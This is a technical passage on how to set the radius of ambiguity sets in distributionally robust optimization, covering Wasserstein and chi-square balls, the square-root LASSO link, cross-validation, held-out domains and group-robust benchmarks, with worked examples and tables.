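The Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem helps explain why a ball must be so large to contain the source. By this theorem, the Wasserstein distance between two distributions equals the largest difference between their averages of any function whose slope never exceeds 1. The radius must therefore be at least the largest sampling error among these functions. In 100 dimensions there are a great many of them, though the user usually cares about the averages of only a few.

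The clinic has 100 recorded waiting times, with a sample mean of 20 minutes and a standard deviation of 10, and the true mean is 21. Adding one minute to every recorded wait gives a distribution with the true mean at a Wasserstein distance of 1. No smaller distance is enough, because the mean cannot move further than the mass does on average. The smallest ball containing a distribution with the true mean therefore has a radius equal to the error of the sample mean. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016) derive this as the simplest case in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*. The standard error here is one minute, so the 95% radius is 1.96 minutes, and it shrinks as 1/√n.

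The tutorial *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) notes that, for other losses too, the smallest radius that keeps the bound valid often shrinks much faster than the radius needed for the ball to contain the source distribution. In a simulation, the source is known, so one can search for that smallest radius directly. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) tries a grid of radii on repeated samples and keeps the smallest one whose certificate holds in at least 95% of trials. With real data, the source is unknown, so the radius has to come from theory.

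### A norm penalty is a Wasserstein ball

For regression, this theory also explains a method that statisticians already used. Linear regression predicts an answer Y as a weighted sum βᵀX of d features. With many features and few examples, least squares fits the noise, so statisticians add a penalty on large coefficients. The square-root LASSO chooses the β that minimizes

√MSE(β) + λ · ‖β‖₁

where MSE is the mean squared error on the sample and ‖β‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Users typically pick λ by cross-validation, which means fitting the model for many values of λ and keeping the one that predicts best on data left out of the fit.

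Suppose an adversary may change the features of each example but not its answer. The square of the largest change to any of an example's features, averaged over all examples, may be at most r². The radius r therefore limits the root-mean-square distance that examples move. Blanchet and colleagues use duality to find the worst mean squared error, but a few elementary steps give the same result.

1. Let eᵢ be the error of the prediction on example i, and aᵢ the largest change to any of its features. The prediction then changes by at most aᵢ · ‖β‖₁. It changes by exactly that much if every feature moves by aᵢ in the direction that its coefficient's sign makes harmful.
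2. The size of the error therefore grows from |eᵢ| to at most |eᵢ| + aᵢ · ‖β‖₁.
3. The root mean square of a sum is at most the sum of the root mean squares. For |eᵢ| it is √MSE, and for aᵢ it is at most r. The worst root mean squared error is therefore at most √MSE + r · ‖β‖₁.
4. The adversary reaches this limit by making each aᵢ proportional to |eᵢ|, that is, by moving the badly predicted examples furthest.

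This is the square-root LASSO with the radius r as its penalty weight λ. Suppose model A has a root mean squared error of 10 and coefficients whose absolute values sum to 5, while model B has 10.5 and 1. The worst-case error is 10 + 5r for A and 10.5 + r for B, so DRO selects B when r exceeds 0.125.

How distance between inputs is measured determines the penalty. If distance is Euclidean instead of the largest change in any one input, the penalty becomes the square root of the sum of squared coefficients, as in ridge regression. Blanchet and colleagues prove similar results for logistic regression and support vector machines, where the worst-case loss is the average loss plus r times a norm of β. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) shows more generally that the worst expected loss in a Wasserstein ball is at most the average loss plus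 r times the steepest slope of the loss, with equality if the loss keeps rising at that slope far from the data.

A loss that counts mistakes jumps from 0 to 1, so it has no finite slope and this formula gives no bound. For the classifier with 500 mistakes on 10,000 examples, the certificate depends on how far each correct example lies from the nearest input the classifier would get wrong. If that distance is 2 for all 9,500 of them, a radius of 0.1 lets the adversary push 5% of the examples into error, which doubles the error rate to 10%. If the distance is only 0.01, a radius of 0.0005 has the same effect. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an extreme example where the true loss is zero but the certificate is 100% at every positive radius, because wrong inputs lie arbitrarily close to the right one.

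### Setting the penalty without cross-validation

Since λ equals the radius, any rule for choosing the radius also sets the penalty. Blanchet and colleagues derive such a rule from a function they call the Robust Wasserstein Profile, which measures how far one must move the sample before the true coefficients are optimal for the moved sample.

1. The true coefficients β* minimize the expected squared error under the source. They are optimal under a given distribution exactly when the prediction error, multiplied by any one of the features, averages zero.
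2. In the sample, these d averages differ from zero by chance, each by an amount of order 1/√n.
3. The profile function gives the least transport that brings all d averages to zero.
4. The radius is the 95% quantile of that distance over repeated samples.

In 95% of large samples, the ball then contains some distribution for which β* is the best choice, though this need not be the source distribution. The adversary has to correct only d averages, not a whole distribution, so the radius shrinks as 1/√n for a fixed number of features. The coefficients that are optimal for at least one distribution in the ball form a 95% confidence region for β*, which also contains the DRO solution.

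The exact quantile depends on β*, which the user doesn't know. Blanchet and colleagues therefore use an upper bound that depends neither on β* nor on the amount of noise. For standardized features and normally distributed noise, it gives:

λ = 1.66 · z / √n

Here z is the 1 − 0.05/(2d) quantile of the standard normal distribution. (The number 1.66 is the square root of π/(π − 2). The paper's formula omits the square root, which gives 2.75, but its limit theorem justifies the smaller constant.) With 300 features and 10,000 examples, z is 3.76 and λ is 0.062. Doubling the number of features raises λ by less than 5%. Statisticians studying regression with many features had already derived penalties of the same form by other arguments, which is some evidence that the rule is sensible.

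The simulations used three useful features, hundreds of useless ones and noise with a variance of 100, so no model can have an expected squared error below 100. The table shows the average error on new data with 300 features.

| Training examples | Penalty from the profile function | Penalty from cross-validation | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 122.6 | 117.3 | 702.7 |
| 700 | 118.0 | 115.5 | 178.4 |
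| 3,500 | 108.4 | 113.8 | 114.8 |
| 10,000 | 106.0 | 112.8 | 107.7 |

Cross-validation did slightly better on small samples, and the profile function did slightly better on large ones. Differences of a few points may not mean much, because with 600 features several of the reported errors fall below 100. On real data from diabetes patients, with 142 training examples, the errors were 0.60 for the profile function, 0.57 for cross-validation and 1.38 without a penalty. The profile function was about as accurate as cross-validation and took much less computation, because it needs only one fit. In the simulations, the worst-case loss was above the lowest achievable loss in 96% to 98% of runs, close to the target of 95%.

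The user of this recipe generally has to estimate how the features vary together and simulate the quantile, because there is no universal value like the 3.84 used in empirical likelihood. The recipe also assumes that the linear model is correct and that the noise is independent of the features.

### Guarantees at a finite sample size

Gao objects that the profile-function result holds only as the sample size goes to infinity with the dimension fixed, but people mostly use robust methods when data are scarce. He proves that a radius of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, works at finite sample sizes for general losses. With high probability, the true loss of every model is simultaneously at most its worst-case loss plus a remainder of order 1/n. At 10,000 examples, 1/√n is 0.01 and 1/n is 0.0001, so the remainder is small unless the constants are very large. The proof bounds the sampling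 error of the mean loss using the slope of the loss, just as a chi-square ball relates that error to the variance.

The dimension no longer appears in the exponent, but it still affects the constants in the bound. This effect is mild in Gao's applications, which include portfolio choice, linear prediction and neural networks with a gradient penalty. The theorem also requires conditions on the source and the loss that a user may be unable to check.

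*Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, 2023) gives bounds without the remainder. According to Li and colleagues, these bounds allow a radius that does not shrink as the sample grows, and they cover some distribution shifts without a penalty for dimension. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (2024) extends the exact guarantees to general losses and transport costs, and concludes that users do not have to keep the radius within a particular regime.

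That freedom is useful, but it weakens the case for treating the radius as a confidence level, because the data and a chosen probability no longer determine the radius. If valid bounds exist at both small and large radii, the confidence level sets only a minimum radius. Above that minimum, the user has to decide how much shift to prepare for, and the theorems don't help with that.

### Budgets by region and by direction

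A single radius also lets the adversary concentrate the whole shift on one part of the data. Suppose a hospital has ten equally common age groups and the ball has a radius of 1. The adversary can move the data in every group by an average of 1 unit, or it can leave nine groups alone and move the tenth by 10 units. Sampling error rarely resembles the second case, because it affects all the groups.

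*Local-discrepancy ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* gives each region of the sample space its own transport budget for the mass that starts there. In the hospital, a budget of 0.1 per group would rule out the lopsided case. The method is meant for users who will solve several problems with the same data and so can't fit the ambiguity set to one loss. They set the budgets by simulating samples from a chosen class of distributions and enlarging the budgets until the set contains the source distribution in the desired share of samples. The method has no analytical finite-sample guarantee yet, so the reliability of its confidence level depends on the choice of that class.

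The radius can also vary by direction. *Distributionally Robust Control with End-to-End Statistically Guaranteed Metric Learning* (2025) learns a distance that weights movement in some directions more heavily than in others. It keeps the coverage guarantee by multiplying the radius by the largest weight. If the weights are 1 and 3 and the original radius is r, the new radius is 3r, so mass can move by 3r in the direction with weight 1 and by r in the direction with weight 3. The new ball contains the old one, so its certificate cannot be lower. The learned weights may lead to a better decision, but the guarantee still comes from the old ball and its exponent of 1/d.

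### Statistical radii shrink, but shifts do not

Like the divergence rules, the Wasserstein rules consider only the distance between the sample and the distribution it came from. For the classifier with 5% errors, the 95% chi-square radius is 0.000384, but covering a 10% error rate at the next hospital requires a radius of at least 0.0526, about 137 times as large. The table shows this gap for other sample sizes at the same 5% error rate.

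| Examples | 95% radius | Worst error in the ball | Radius needed to cover 10% errors, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 | 0.0526 | 10.0% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.00384 | 6.4% | 14 |
| 10,000 | 0.000384 | 5.4% | 137 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000384 | 5.04% | 13,700 |

The two radii agree only at about 73 examples, when the hospital would have seen about four mistakes, so few that the chi-square approximation is doubtful. Beyond about 73 examples, each additional one reduces the protection against the next hospital, although the next hospital has not changed.

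The same happens with Wasserstein balls. If the clinic records 10,000 waiting times with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, the 95% radius for the mean is 0.2 minutes. If it then loses a doctor and every wait grows by five minutes, the source moves by a Wasserstein distance of 5 minutes, about 25 times the radius. A ball that covers the whole source in 100 dimensions may be wide enough to include a real shift, but only because the radius barely shrinks as the sample grows in that many dimensions. Two hospitals with the same sample would get the same radius, even if one never changes and the other is about to replace all its scanners.

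Some researchers use one Wasserstein ball to account for both sampling error and possible shift. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) takes this approach and notes that the protection holds whenever the test distribution lies in the ball. By the triangle inequality, that is certain if the radius is at least the distance from the sample to the source distribution plus the distance from the source to the test distribution. Statistical theory can bound only the first of these distances.

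A defender of statistical radii can reply that they were always meant to protect against overfitting. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn present DRO as a remedy for the optimizer's curse, in which a decision tuned to one sample performs worse than expected on another, even when both come from the same distribution. Gao likewise judges the radius by how well a model generalizes from the sample to the distribution that produced it. For this purpose, a radius that shrinks to zero as the sample grows is correct, and the factor of 137 is not a flaw in the theorems, which were never meant to cover a new hospital.

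The reply is right about the theorems, but it doesn't help users who also want protection against distribution shift. Blanchet and colleagues, in their review of DRO and robust statistics, count both shift and overfitting among the problems that DRO addresses, but a radius set from a confidence level protects only against overfitting. For linear regression, the resulting model is a square-root LASSO with a penalty of, say, 0.062. Few people would expect such a penalty to prepare a model for a new hospital, and calling the model distributionally robust does not change how it will perform there.

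## The radius as a tuning parameter: cross-validation and held-out shifts

The tuning view treats the radius like a neural network's learning rate or regularization weight, which no theory determines. Users try several values and keep the one that works best on held-out data. They care about the loss in deployment, so whether the ball contains a particular distribution matters to them only if it lowers that loss. For linear regression, the radius is the same number as a penalty weight that statisticians already choose by cross-validation.

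Kannan, Bayraksan and Luedtke (2020), in *Residuals-based distributionally robust optimization with covariate information*, give two further reasons to tune the radius. The formulas for it usually contain unknown constants, and even with good estimates of those constants the radius is typically too large. Tuning avoids both problems, but it needs unseen data that resemble the deployment data, and the main difficulty is finding such data.

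### Cross-validation step by step

Kannan and colleagues study a decision maker who has some useful information before deciding. An investor who divides money among ten assets, for example, can look at economic indicators that help to predict returns. They fit a regression that forecasts returns from the indicators and add each of its past errors to the current forecast. The resulting list of possible returns is the nominal distribution. The simplest of their three algorithms ignores the indicators when it chooses the radius:

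1. Split the data at random into five parts.
2. Set one part aside. Solve the DRO problem on the other four parts at each of 28 candidate radii, which are zero and 1 to 9 times 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1.
3. Compute the average cost of each of the 28 decisions on the part set aside.
4. Repeat this for every part, and average the five costs for each radius.
5. Keep the radius with the lowest average cost, and solve the DRO problem once more on all the data.

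This requires solving 141 DRO problems. That is quick for a portfolio, but each problem is a full training run for a neural network, so people who train networks often use only one validation set and a few candidate radii.

The second algorithm also uses the indicators. It solves the problem for up to 50 observed sets of indicator values in each part, or up to 7,000 problems in total. The third chooses a new radius for every new set of indicator values. The data contain few if any returns observed under exactly those conditions, so the algorithm fits a second regression to the part set aside and uses it to simulate such returns.

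Kannan and colleagues tested the algorithms on simulated data with up to 100 indicators, of which three mattered. In almost every setting, a Wasserstein ball with a tuned radius gave better decisions than a radius of zero, and the advantage shrank as the sample grew. The second algorithm was the exception when the true relationship was quadratic, the regression was linear and the sample was large. The radius it chose did not shrink to zero, and its decisions were worse than those made with a radius of zero. Part of the reason may be that the algorithm tests a decision made for one set of indicator values on returns from all of them, so it minimizes a slightly different cost from the one the investor will face. The third algorithm did better in this setting. Tuning the radius can therefore do harm even when the validation and deployment data have the same distribution.

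Luck partly determines which radius has the lowest validation loss. Suppose two radii give classifiers with error rates near 5% on 10,000 held-out examples, and on 200 of these examples one classifier is right and the other wrong. The difference between their error rates then has a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points, so a gap of 0.2 points is weak evidence that one radius is better. The selected classifier's validation loss also tends to be lower than its true loss, so it cannot serve as a certificate.

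### What a small radius changes

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017) argue in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* that average loss is the wrong measure to use when the radius is small. They show that a little robustness substantially reduces the variance of the reward on new data, but its effect on the mean is almost an order of magnitude smaller.

Suppose a shop orders x units, its expected cost is 100 + (x − 10)², and the standard deviation of the cost is 2x. Without robustness, the best order is 10 units. With a chi-square ball of radius r, the worst-case cost is the mean plus √r standard deviations, or 100 + (x − 10)² + 2x√r, which is lowest at x = 10 − √r.

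| Radius r | Order | Expected cost | Variance of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 400 |
| 0.01 | 9.9 | 100.01 | 392 |
| 0.09 | 9.7 | 100.09 | 376 |
| 1 | 9 | 101 | 324 |

The expected cost is flat near its minimum at 10 units, so a small step away raises it only in proportion to the square of the step. The variance has a slope there, so it falls roughly in proportion to the step. At a radius of 0.01, the variance falls by 2% and the expected cost rises by 0.01%.

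A shop that compared these radii by expected cost alone would choose zero and give up a reduction in variance that would barely raise that cost. Gotoh and colleagues instead calculate the mean and variance of the out-of-sample reward at each level of robustness and plot the pairs as a curve, the robust mean-variance frontier, which they approximate by bootstrapping. The user can then choose the level beyond which a further cut in variance would lower the mean reward too much.

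The value of a lower variance in the loss depends on the user. A hospital that classifies thousands of scans a month cares mostly about the average loss, because the variation between scans evens out. But a low variance also makes the expected loss less sensitive to errors in the estimated probabilities, because the worst-case mean grows with the variance. The mean-variance frontier shows how much of this protection each radius gives, and the user still has to decide how much they want.

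### Choosing the radius so that the certificate holds

A planner who sets next month's budget from a certificate needs the certificate to be high enough to cover the actual loss, even if another radius would give a slightly lower average loss. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* chooses the radius for this purpose. Its simulations split 500 validation outcomes into 50 batches of 10. For each candidate radius, the procedure solves the DRO problem and counts the batches whose average loss is no higher than the certificate. It keeps the smallest radius for which this count is at least 45. If no candidate qualifies, it doubles the largest one until the count reaches 45.

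The paper records the average validation loss but does not use it to choose the radius. Taking the smallest radius that passes is essential, because a large enough radius always passes. In the paper's purchasing problem, the largest possible radius leads the buyer to order for the highest possible demand, and the certificate then always holds.

The paper also warns that covering the average losses of small batches is different from covering the true expected loss, and from having the ambiguity set contain the whole distribution. Suppose the classifier with 5% errors is deployed on the source distribution, and the user wants the certificate to cover 90% of batches of 10 examples. One mistake gives a batch an error rate of 10%, and about 40% of batches contain at least one. The certificate must therefore be at least 10%, which is twice the true error rate and covers 91% of batches.

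| Examples per batch | Certificate needed | Chi-square radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.053 |
| 100 | 8% | 0.019 |
| 1,000 | 5.9% | 0.0017 |

The distribution does not shift in this example, but the radius varies by a factor of 30 with the batch size. The batch should therefore be a unit that the user cares about, such as a month of patients. In the paper's study of power outages in Indianapolis, each batch is the set of outages at one substation in one month.

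Fifty batches is also a small sample, and a radius whose true coverage is 85% still covers 45 or more of them about 22% of the time. Because the procedure takes the smallest radius that passes, several radii that are too small may each get a chance to pass by luck. The paper therefore measures the chosen radius's coverage again on 500 fresh outcomes.

In the outage study, each method keeps adjusting its radius by multiplying a baseline by a factor that depends on coverage over the previous 12 months. If the certificate held in only 80% of cases, the factor rises by 1, and if it held in all of them, the factor falls by about 0.11. The factor therefore rises faster after failures than it falls after successes.

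Tuning the radius on validation data works for a shifted target only if the data come from that target. They do in the simulations, including one in which the average outcome moves from about 0.42 in training to 0.57 afterwards. But a user with hundreds of labelled outcomes from deployment could also refit the model, which eventually became competitive in that simulation as the sample grew.

### Why validation data from the source favour a small radius

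Most users have data only from the source distribution, and the average loss on that data does not measure protection against shift. With unlimited data, ERM finds the model with the lowest expected loss on the source distribution, and a DRO model can at best equal it. The radius with the lowest validation loss therefore tends to shrink as the sample grows. Kannan and colleagues say that the radius from their simplest algorithm necessarily converges to zero.

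In the earlier example, model A has a steady loss of 0.3, and model B has a loss of 0.1 on 90% of examples and 1.1 on the hard 10%. DRO selects A only when the radius is above about 0.11. B has the lower average loss on held-out source data, so cross-validation always picks a radius below 0.11, and therefore B, however much source data is available. If 30% of cases at the next hospital are hard, B's loss rises to 0.4 while A's stays at 0.3.

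Cross-validation often chooses a positive radius when data are scarce, because the radius then reduces overfitting. It can also do so with plenty of data if the model is systematically wrong, as the linear regression was for quadratic returns. Neither result is evidence that the radius is large enough for a new hospital.

### Holding out a whole domain

The obvious remedy is to validate on data that differ from the training data. A developer with scans from four hospitals can train on three at each candidate radius, measure the loss on the fourth, and repeat until every hospital has been left out once. She then keeps the radius with the lowest average loss. This is leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, where a domain is any source of data with its own distribution.

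*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared leave-one-domain-out cross-validation with two other selection methods in image classification, where the domains might be photographs, sketches and cartoons of the same objects. One holds out a random part of every training domain, which suits a user who expects the new domain to resemble the training mixture. The other validates on the test domain. Nobody can do that before deployment, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz treated it as an oracle and evaluated only the final model, once for each hyperparameter setting, without early stopping.

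In "In Search of Lost Domain Generalization", Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a method for generalizing to new domains is incomplete until it specifies how to select its settings. When they tuned every method with the same care, none beat ERM by more than one percentage point on average, including Group DRO, which minimizes the loss on the worst domain. Some gains that earlier papers credited to robust methods may therefore have come from better tuning or a more favourable selection rule.

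Leaving out a domain has two drawbacks. Each candidate model trains on fewer domains than the final one, so the best radius for three hospitals may be too large for four. The choice also depends strongly on which domains are available. In the example of models A and B, the two models have equal loss at a hospital where 20% of cases are hard. If 15% of cases at the held-out hospital are hard, B's loss is 0.25 and the developer chooses a radius below 0.11. If 30% are hard, she chooses a radius above 0.11.

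### Validation with group labels

When domains differ only in how common certain groups are, group labels make it possible to hold out a shift without collecting new data. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, use benchmarks of this kind. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most training images show waterbirds on water or landbirds on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, and blond men appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

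A model that relies on the background or on gender does well on average and badly on the rare group. Jo and colleagues choose settings and stopping points by worst-group accuracy on the validation data, as is common. Their test results, in percent, show how much performance depends on the selection criterion. Their own method, the hierarchical set, allows for changes within groups as well as in group proportions.

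| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.3 | 62.6 | 94.9 | 47.7 |
| Group DRO | 92.7 | 90.6 | 92.6 | 89.3 |
| Hierarchical set | 92.6 | 90.8 | 92.7 | 90.4 |

Selecting by average accuracy would favor ERM on both data sets, while selecting by worst-group accuracy would favor a robust method on both. The methods chosen by the two rules differ in worst-group accuracy by up to 43 points, far more than the robust methods differ from each other.

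The shift built into the Waterbirds validation set is also very large. Half the waterbirds and half the landbirds appear on each background. If the share of waterbirds stays as it is in training, these group proportions have a chi-square divergence of about 4.3 from those in training. With an ordinary chi-square ball of that radius, the certified bound on worst-case error for the classifier with 5% errors would be 50%. Jo and colleagues avoid this problem by letting only the group proportions vary without limit and placing a separate, small Wasserstein ball around each group.

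Worst-group selection depends on few examples. The CelebA test set contains 180 blond men, so an accuracy of 90% on them has a standard error of 2.2 points, which is larger than the gap between Group DRO and the hierarchical set. The user must also know in advance which groups matter and label them.

### Splitting the training data to imitate a shift

Validation on a known group still assumes that the group itself stays the same. Jo and colleagues wanted a radius for changes within groups, and they did not want to look at shifted data to choose it. They split the training data to imitate a shift, an idea they credit to Duchi and Namkoong's 2021 paper *Learning models with uniform performance via distributionally robust optimization*. Their procedure has four steps:

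1. Take the network's internal representation of each image, from the layer before its final one.
2. Use t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together, to arrange the images along a line. Rank the images within each group by their position.
3. Hold out the top fifth of each group and train on the rest. Then do the same with the bottom fifth.
4. Choose the radius with the highest accuracy on the minority group across the two splits.

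On Waterbirds, one end of the line contained mostly birds with long beaks and the other mostly birds with short beaks. This makes the split harder than a random one, because the model must classify birds unlike those it trained on. But the held-out sets are tiny. The original training data has only 56 waterbirds on land, and a fifth of them is 11 images, so one mistake changes the accuracy on a split by about 9 percentage points.

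To test the result, Jo and colleagues changed the minority group between training and test. In CelebA, the blond men wore no glasses in the training set but all wore them in the test set. In Colored MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, they rotated the minority group's test images by 90 degrees. The table gives the accuracy on the worst group, in percent, averaged over three runs. LISA and PDE are other methods that use group labels.

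| Method | CelebA, original | CelebA, changed | Colored MNIST, original | Colored MNIST, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 89.3 | 59.8 | 73.1 | 65.9 |
| LISA | 89.3 | 60.6 | 73.3 | 42.9 |
| PDE | 91.0 | 56.3 | 72.6 | 65.3 |
| Hierarchical set | 90.4 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 71.8 |

PDE had the highest worst-group accuracy on the original CelebA data and the lowest of these four methods after the change. The hierarchical set's accuracy fell the least on both data sets, but it still fell 18 points on CelebA. Its lead can't be credited to the selection rule alone, because the other methods have no radius within groups to tune.

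The Waterbirds results are harder to interpret because accuracy on the worst group was higher after the shift than before, both for Group DRO (91.7% against 90.6%) and for the hierarchical set (93.7% against 90.8%). This happened because three species of landbird were mislabelled as waterbirds in the original data. After Jo and colleagues corrected the labels, accuracy before the shift rose to 94.1% and 95.1%, and both methods did worse under the shift, as expected. The correction raised Group DRO's accuracy before the shift by 3.5 points, while the two methods had differed by only 0.2 points on the uncorrected data.

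### Grids, defaults and penalties

Applied researchers often choose the radius less carefully than this. Jo and colleagues write that many robust learning methods rely on "heuristic or even arbitrary choices" for the size of the ambiguity set, because the extent of the shift is generally unknown.

Even a careful search depends on its list of candidate radii. Kannan and colleagues took their grid of 0 to 0.9 from a portfolio study by Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn. This was reasonable because they had matched their simulated returns to that study, but the same grid would be on the wrong scale for returns measured in percent. Jo and colleagues tried eight values, from 12/255 to 96/255, for the radius of the smallest group. The maximum pixel brightness is 255, but their radius measures distance between internal representations, which have no such scale.

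By default, they make the radius of every other group inversely proportional to the square root of its size. On Waterbirds, the 3,498 landbirds on land therefore get a radius about an eighth of that for the 56 waterbirds on land. This makes sense for sampling error, which shrinks at the same rate as a group grows, but it gives no reason to think that a small group will shift further than a large one.

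A search over radii can also stop too early. On the changed Waterbirds data, worst-group accuracy kept improving as the radius grew, which suggests that the best radius may lie beyond the range searched. The diagnostic-transport paper avoids this problem by extending the grid until the criterion is satisfied.

Selecting the radius on the test set is worse than using a poor grid, because it inflates the reported result. Suppose models trained at eight radii each have a true accuracy of 90% on blond men, and their errors on the 180 blond men in the CelebA test set are independent. The best of the eight will then score about 93% on average. This inflation of about three points is larger than the spread among the four methods in the table on the original CelebA data. In practice the inflation would be smaller, because models trained at neighbouring radii make many of the same mistakes.

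Many deep learning methods replace the radius with a penalty. In *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs*, Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues (2025) let the adversary choose any group weights, but subtract from its objective λ times the KL divergence between those weights and a set of reference weights. Without the penalty, the adversary could put all the weight on one group. With it, the adversary's best response is to multiply each group's reference weight by e^(loss/λ) and rescale the results to sum to one.

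With a fixed penalty λ, the effective radius shrinks as the model improves. If the penalty is applied to single examples, with a loss of 1 for a mistake and λ = 1, each mistake gets e, or about 2.7, times the weight of a correct answer. For a classifier with 5% errors, the adversary moves to a KL divergence of 0.043, with a worst-case error of 12.5%. If training reduces the errors to 1%, the same λ gives a divergence of only 0.0097. Reporting λ alone therefore does not show how large a shift the model was trained against.

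Feoktistov and colleagues also change the weights gradually instead of computing the adversary's best response at every step. Early in training, a high loss may mean only that the network has not yet learned an example, and the exact best response can make the network overfit to outliers. The speed of this change is another setting to tune, and it also affects how robust the trained network is.

### Learning the radius together with the model

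Learning the radius along with the model's parameters is difficult because minimizing a training objective usually drives the radius to zero. The worst-case loss never falls as the radius grows, so its minimum over the radius is at zero. The average loss on the training sample is also lowest at zero, where the method reduces to ERM. Something other than the training objective therefore has to keep the radius above zero.

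*Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* uses a calibration loss to help train a network that predicts a radius for its return forecasts in each period. The loss adds a penalty of 0.9 for each unit by which the forecast error exceeds the radius, and 0.1 for each unit by which the error falls below it. These penalties balance when the radius exceeds the error 90% of the time. Other terms in the training loss favor good investment decisions and small, stable radii.

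The paper tested the method on 20 American stocks over 515 trading days. With the calibration loss, the radius covered the forecast error on 75.5% of days, well below the 90% target. Without that loss, coverage fell to zero, the average radius fell from 24.3 to 1.0, and the annual return fell from 26.3% to -10.6%. Removing the fine-tuning on investment decisions barely changed the results, with a return of 26.2%. In this experiment, the benefit of the learned radius came from forecasting the size of errors, not from optimizing the final objective.

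A fixed radius chosen on validation data did slightly better than the learned one, with an annual return of 27.5% and a Sharpe ratio (return relative to volatility) of 1.34 against 1.30. The learned radius was smaller on average, 24.3 against 35.4, and gave slightly smaller losses on the worst days. One test period with one set of stocks is not enough to show which is better, but the experiment gives little reason to replace a simple validated radius with a learned one.

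### Whether the chosen radius only reflects the shift someone held out

The main objection to tuning on a held-out shift is that the radius may suit only that shift. The CelebA results support this objection. Models selected by worst-group accuracy handled a change in the number of blond men, but three of the four lost about 30 points or more when those men wore glasses. The validation data included blond men but not this change to them. The objection also applies to splits of the training data, since no split of upright digits will contain a rotated one.

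A practitioner can reply that every choice of radius rests on some assumption about the future, and that a held-out shift at least makes the assumption visible. Colleagues can judge whether the next hospital will resemble the held-out one, which they can't do with a radius of 0.05 taken from another paper. The practitioner could also hold out several different shifts and see how much the best radius varies between them. If the best radius is 0.02 for a new scanner and 2 for a new country, no average of the two suits both.

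This reply is convincing when the held-out shifts are numerous and resemble the one to come. Suppose the next hospital is a random draw from the same population as the hospitals in the data. The chance that it is harder for the model than every one of k held-out hospitals is then 1/(k + 1), provided each held-out test uses a model trained without that hospital. With three hospitals the chance is 25%, and with 19 it is 5%. Adding more scans from the same hospitals does not change these figures. Most developers have data from few domains, so they choose the radius from only a handful of observed shifts.

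Tuning also cannot make up for an ambiguity set of the wrong shape. Jo and colleagues ran ordinary Wasserstein DRO, with one ball around all the data, at a wide range of radii on the changed Waterbirds and CelebA data. At every radius, its worst-group accuracy was well below that of the hierarchical set, because moving images a short distance cannot make a rare group common. Kannan and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale. They tuned the radii of an f-divergence ball and a Wasserstein ball in the same way, but the f-divergence ball, which can only reweight the observed errors, barely improved on a radius of zero when there were few indicators.

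## The radius as an estimate of how far the data will move

A user who sets the radius to 0.05 to cover distribution shift is claiming that the target distribution will lie within 0.05 of the nominal distribution. Labelled data from deployment could eventually prove her wrong. She should therefore base the radius on an estimate of the likely shift instead of picking the value that does best on some validation set. But she needs the estimate before deployment, when she has little or no data from the target.

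### The smallest group that needs protection

If only the mix of cases will change, the size of the groups is enough to set a radius. Suppose 10% of a hospital's scans show children, and the hospital's classifier moves to a children's clinic. If scans of children look the same in both places, the target distribution is one group within the source distribution. Write α for the subpopulation fraction, the share of the data made up by the smallest group the user wants to protect. The chi-square distance from the whole source distribution to such a group is at most 1/α − 1:

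1. The ratio in the chi-square divergence is an example's probability within the group divided by its probability in the whole distribution. The group supplies a share α of the whole, so the ratio never exceeds 1/α.
2. The ratio averages 1 over the whole distribution. The average of (ratio − 1)² therefore equals the average of ratio² minus 1.
3. Averaging ratio² over the whole distribution is the same as averaging the ratio over the group, because weighting the whole distribution by the ratio turns it into the group. That average is at most 1/α.

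The distance is exactly 1/α − 1 if no example could belong to both the group and the rest of the data, as when every scan comes with the patient's age. For the children, the radius is 9. A chi-square ball is convex, so this ball also contains every mixture of groups that each make up at least 10% of the data. The user has to choose the smallest group share to cover, but she doesn't have to specify the groups.

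To protect minority groups without group labels, Hashimoto et al. (2018) used the larger radius (1/α − 1)², which is 81 for a 10% group. One can get this radius by replacing the average of (ratio − 1)² with the largest value of (ratio − 1)², assuming the group is at most half the data. The table compares the two radii for the classifier with 500 mistakes on 10,000 examples.

| Smallest group | Radius 1/α − 1 | Worst error in the ball | Radius (1/α − 1)² | Worst error in the ball | Highest error such a group can have |
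|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 26.8% | 1 | 26.8% | 10% |
| 20% | 4 | 48.6% | 16 | 92.2% | 25% |
| 10% | 9 | 70.4% | 81 | 100% | 50% |
| 5% | 19 | 100% | 361 | 100% | 100% |

A 10% group has 1,000 examples, at most 500 of which are mistakes, so its error rate can't exceed 50%. But even the smaller radius allows 70%, because the worst distribution in that ball gives each mistake 14 times its weight in the sample, while restricting the sample to a 10% group multiplies a weight by at most 10. KL divergence gives an even looser bound, because a 10% group lies within ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, of the sample, and a KL ball of that radius allows an error rate of about 89%.

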